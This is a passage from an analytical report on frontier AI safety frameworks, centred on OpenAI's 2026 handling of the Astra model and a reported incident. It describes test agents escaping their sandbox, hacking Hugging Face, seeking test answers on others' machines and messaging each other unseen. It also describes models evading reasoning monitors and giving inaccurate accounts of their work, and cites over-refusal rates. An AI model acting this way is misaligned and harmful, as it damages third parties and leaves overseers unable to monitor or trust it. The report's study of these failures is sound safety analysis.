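Google DeepMind has made its thresholds less precise too. Its earlier threshold for AI research gave a doubling of the pace of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The September 2025 version refers only to acceleration "from historical rates". This makes it harder for outsiders to argue that the company has missed a model crossing the threshold.

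### Cases that help to separate the arguments

A case is most informative when a developer's safeguards are not ready, its framework requires a halt, and the test results leave room for doubt. The developer then has to give something up if it declares. Astra is the closest case in the table.

Muse Spark 1.1's score on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 65.4 to 92.9 per cent in three months, but it scored below 1 per cent on two other cyberattack tests, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 14.8 and 26 per cent. Meta could have cited those low scores and rated the model's risk without safeguards as moderate, the same cybersecurity rating it had given the original Muse Spark. Instead, it wrote that it could not rule out "high risk".

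This supports the honest-declaration argument, because the developer was in real doubt and chose the cautious option when declaring required only safeguards that it could supply. The safeguards had a drawback, as the model wrongly refused 5.7 per cent of harmless cybersecurity requests in one test, compared with 1.3 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 11 per cent for the original Muse Spark. These refusals were a small burden compared with withholding the model from sale.

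Fear of the law is a less convincing explanation for Meta's caution. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A fine of that size would not persuade a company as wealthy as Meta to accept a long halt, though it might persuade it to add a few more filters.

The honest-declaration argument fits the case of Claude Opus 4.6 less well. Anthropic found that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research, even though declaring that it had would have required little beyond the sabotage report the company was already publishing.

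The finding may have been correct. If it was wrong, the burden of the required response cannot be the main reason, and less burdensome options would not have helped. Anthropic might instead have feared the publicity, or its staff might have been reluctant to announce that AI could replace a junior colleague.

Testing GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex in the same trials, with the best methods now available, could help show why OpenAI rated only the newer model High. A large jump in ability between the two would suggest that OpenAI raised its rating when the models became more capable. If the older model proved just as dangerous, OpenAI would have released it without the safeguards required for a High rating, and investigators could ask whether those safeguards were ready at the time. If they were not, a High rating would have forced OpenAI to delay the release, giving the company a motive to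 rate the model lower.

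## OpenAI's partial halt over the Astra model in 2026

The Astra declaration is the only one of the seven that led a developer to stop some of its own work. But OpenAI had stopped other work a few weeks earlier because of an accident, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold contributed to the later halt.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models acted as agents, taking long series of actions without human direction, and had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. Some agents that could not solve their test problems searched for the answers on other companies' computers. An unreleased research model did most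 of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's products, played a smaller part. The models also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. The security team rebuilt the service and the tests resumed, but the people leading that work did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI investigated after an alert on 19 July and disclosed its role two days later.

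Fixing a fault and carrying on is one of the mildest responses a developer can choose, and here it failed within days. OpenAI calculated that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also had monitoring tools in July but had not applied them to these tests. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model, according to 杨's report on a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*.

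### The pauses of July and August

OpenAI's first pause was broad. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work in which they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each project before letting it resume. It also quarantined the weights of the research model behind the break-in. The quarantine may be the closest OpenAI came to a full halt, but the company lost no sales from it because it had never planned to release that model.

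The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra, but did not give the dates. If the pause began on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role, it ended on 4 August, three days before the company declared anything about a threshold. That week, an OpenAI employee told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

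OpenAI made the declaration on 7 August. The night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, it had concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. Altman wrote that the company needed "a little longer" to release the model safely, "but hopefully not too long", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

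On 18 August OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold, along with many other jobs involving Astra. Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment at the company, told reporters that things were far from back to normal, 杨 reported. OpenAI restarted the large run ten days later.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What continued | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 19 July | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Research without that access | The Hugging Face incident |
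| Two weeks, dates unpublished | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Other research and product work | The Hugging Face incident |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of the new security requirements | Work on Astra that met them | Doubt about Astra's hacking ability |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned run, for a future version of Astra | Smaller training runs and tests | The incident, Astra and rapid research progress together |

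### Rated Critical, then released

On 1 September OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to rating Astra Critical, the first of its models at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system during expert-led tests and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, the company judged its safeguards good enough for release, and it launched the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

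A limited group of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also block some legitimate security work.

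OpenAI therefore mainly restricted what the model would do, rather than who could buy it. Ordinary customers soon had access to a model rated Critical, and OpenAI relied on refusals, filters and monitoring to keep them from misusing it. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The roughly one in twelve attempts that got past the refusals would still have met the other safeguards.

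Monitoring, one of those other safeguards, had become weaker. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. This matters because OpenAI believed this kind of monitoring would have caught the July break-in.

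OpenAI answered that the findings came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. In tests modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. The company took the trend seriously but released Astra while still investigating the trend.

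### A second pause and a cancelled release

In September another research model gained limited internet access, this time through a configuration error. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 23 October the company announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By 29 September, news reports had mentioned a suspension of training with tools. If that was the same pause, it lasted more than three weeks, longer than the summer's two-week pause.

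OpenAI had restarted its large run on 28 August because it believed its new security requirements were in place. The September incident suggests that those requirements had a gap or that the company had not applied them everywhere. OpenAI stopped again after the incident and resumed with a stricter rule.

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its own work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users what it had done. OpenAI decided to put the effort into making its next models safer instead.

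OpenAI did not link the cancellation to a capability threshold, but the two may be indirectly related. Its framework lists a lack of deceptive behaviour as one argument the company can use to show that a highly capable model is safe. If GPT-6.1 Astra was also Critical, which seems likely for a successor, its dishonesty would have weakened that argument.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release when no rule about hacking or weapons requires it to. OpenAI sacrificed fairly little, though. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so customers missed an upgrade but kept the product they had.

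### What the framework required

The International AI Safety Report 2026 summarises OpenAI's response to a Critical model as halting further development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" only until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". To end the halt, OpenAI has to specify these standards, which is easier than meeting them. A separate passage is stricter and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is still in development.

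Suppose OpenAI writes a rule on Monday that all work on Critical models must be done on isolated computers, and half of its projects do not comply. If that rule is a complete standard, the duty to halt everything ends on Monday, but the other passage still requires OpenAI to stop the non-compliant half. OpenAI did roughly this on 7 August when it paused only the non-compliant work, which was consistent with the framework if a full standard existed by then.

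It is doubtful that the standards the framework requires existed at the time. OpenAI had specified something, since it referred to strengthened security requirements on 7 August. But on 18 August it was still collecting evidence of alignment before starting its largest run, and it later explained that it had held back the larger runs while it "established higher bars" for safety and security. Holding those runs until the bars existed is what the framework requires. Letting smaller-scale work on Astra continue fits the framework less well, because the rule covers development in general and makes no exception for small runs.

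OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt had not begun. On 7 August it had only failed to rule out Critical capability, and the framework requires a halt when a model has that capability. It calls for extra safeguards when OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach that level. When OpenAI gave Astra a definite rating on 1 September, the large run had been going for four days and only some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. On this reading, the main run was never stopped while Astra had a definite Critical rating.

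OpenAI did not meet the expectation in its 2025 framework that it would update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August it promised a revision. eWeek took this as an admission that the framework was outdated, though OpenAI wrote more mildly that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing document. When it rated Astra two weeks later, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI (2026) had published a governance framework in May, but that document explains how the company's practices fit new laws and keeps the older framework as "the foundation". It is unclear whether the promised revision has appeared since September.

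OpenAI developed the standard for Critical models, applied it to Astra and judged that Astra had passed, all within a few weeks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticised even the 2025 framework's standard for High models as "super vague", saying that nobody could tell how much assurance would be enough. This criticism applies more strongly to the Critical level, for which the framework gave no standard. OpenAI's defence is that it published its main test results, including unfavourable ones, and described what it had changed. Readers can use those results to judge the model, but not to check whether it met a standard that the company had set beforehand.

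An escape clause also allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements if it confirmed that a rival had released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and stayed more protective than that rival. OpenAI did not announce any such change for Astra.

### How much of the slowdown the threshold caused

OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, and said that rapid progress in its research had made the work more urgent. Altman told reporters that no single event had been decisive. According to 杨, he pointed to a series of research findings in which models had been misaligned to varying degrees.

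The Astra threshold cannot explain the first pause, which was OpenAI's response to a break-in that did not involve Astra. It probably does not explain the two-week pause either. It is a more likely explanation for three other measures. After the August determination, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It also paused the work on Astra that fell short of the new requirements and delayed the model's release. The threshold may partly explain the hold on the largest run, since OpenAI gave all three reasons for it.

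The incident may have made OpenAI's response to the threshold milder or stricter than it would otherwise have been. By 7 August the company had spent more than two weeks strengthening its research systems, so it could keep more of its Astra work going than a company starting from nothing. But its executives had just had to explain a break-in to the public, which gave them good reason to be careful.

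### The off-ramp reading

On 7 August OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached a level whose listed response was to halt development. Defenders of the off-ramp argument can point out that the company stopped only part of the work and released the model 27 days later. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards to the company's leaders, should also strive for actions "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" that still reduce the risk. An employee who wanted to stop all work on Astra would have had to explain why a partial stop was not enough, as under Anthropic's 2025 rule on interim measures.

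OpenAI might not have halted even if it had lacked milder options. Its framework listed no milder response for Critical hacking ability, and the company still found one. If managers can treat a few weeks of security work as satisfying an instruction to halt, then removing graduated responses from the rest of the framework would probably not have changed what they did. The case is at least as good evidence for the objection that developers can improvise a middle option as it is for the claim that they use listed options instead of halting.

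A stricter condition for ending the hold might have made more difference. OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were sufficient, whereas an American bank regulator that wants to postpone closing a critically weak bank needs a second agency to agree. If OpenAI had needed an outside reviewer's approval to end the hold, it could still have continued its compliant work.

### The honest-declaration reading

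The strongest evidence on the other side is that OpenAI announced its doubt about Astra the day after forming it, based on a few days of testing. It could have waited for clearer results, or rated Astra High as it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol. Instead it warned the public and voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

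The response also disrupted OpenAI's work more than was necessary just to look careful. The company described "great cost and delays" to its research, and moved staff to security and alignment. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers.

But OpenAI was already paying much of this cost because of the incident, and the cost condition for declaring counts only the extra cost of a declaration. Suppose pausing work and rebuilding security costs a company 40, and an accident has already forced it to spend 30. Declaring a crossing then costs only 10 more. If the company expects silence to cost 18, it will declare after the accident, but would have stayed silent without it. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, were also investigating the incident that summer, which may have made silence riskier.

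OpenAI made its declaration even though its framework had the words "halt further development" next to the level in question. If a required halt deters developers as strongly as Karnofsky feared, the company should have been slow to declare. Perhaps a required halt deters less than he thought, which would somewhat weaken the honest-declaration argument. Or perhaps OpenAI's managers found it easy to declare because they never expected the rule to stop them for long. The response would then have been flexible in practice, which would somewhat strengthen the argument.

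### Evidence that would decide between the readings

The Safety Advisory Group's records would be the most useful evidence. If the group recommended on 6 August that OpenAI stop all work on Astra, and its leaders chose to stop only the non-compliant part, the milder option replaced a full halt. If the group's members were leaning towards a High rating until somebody pointed out that compliant work could continue, the milder option led to the declaration. The records could show both, since different people may have been under different pressures.

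Test results from earlier versions of Astra would show whether the declaration was as prompt as it looked. If a version from June scored as well as the one OpenAI tested in August, the company had grounds for a declaration before the incident, when declaring would have hurt it far more, but did not make one.

Investigators would also want to know the conditions for restarting the large run and when OpenAI wrote them. The hold would count as a narrow but genuine halt if OpenAI set the conditions before seeing the results and then kept to them. If managers relaxed them as the launch approached, the hold gave less protection than its length suggests.

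The last piece of evidence is the launch date OpenAI had in mind before 7 August. The company says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but not by how much. The declaration cost it about a week of sales if it had planned to launch in the last week of August, and two or three weeks if it had planned to launch in the middle of the month. The longer delay would be a more serious test of whether a developer will give up sales to answer honestly.
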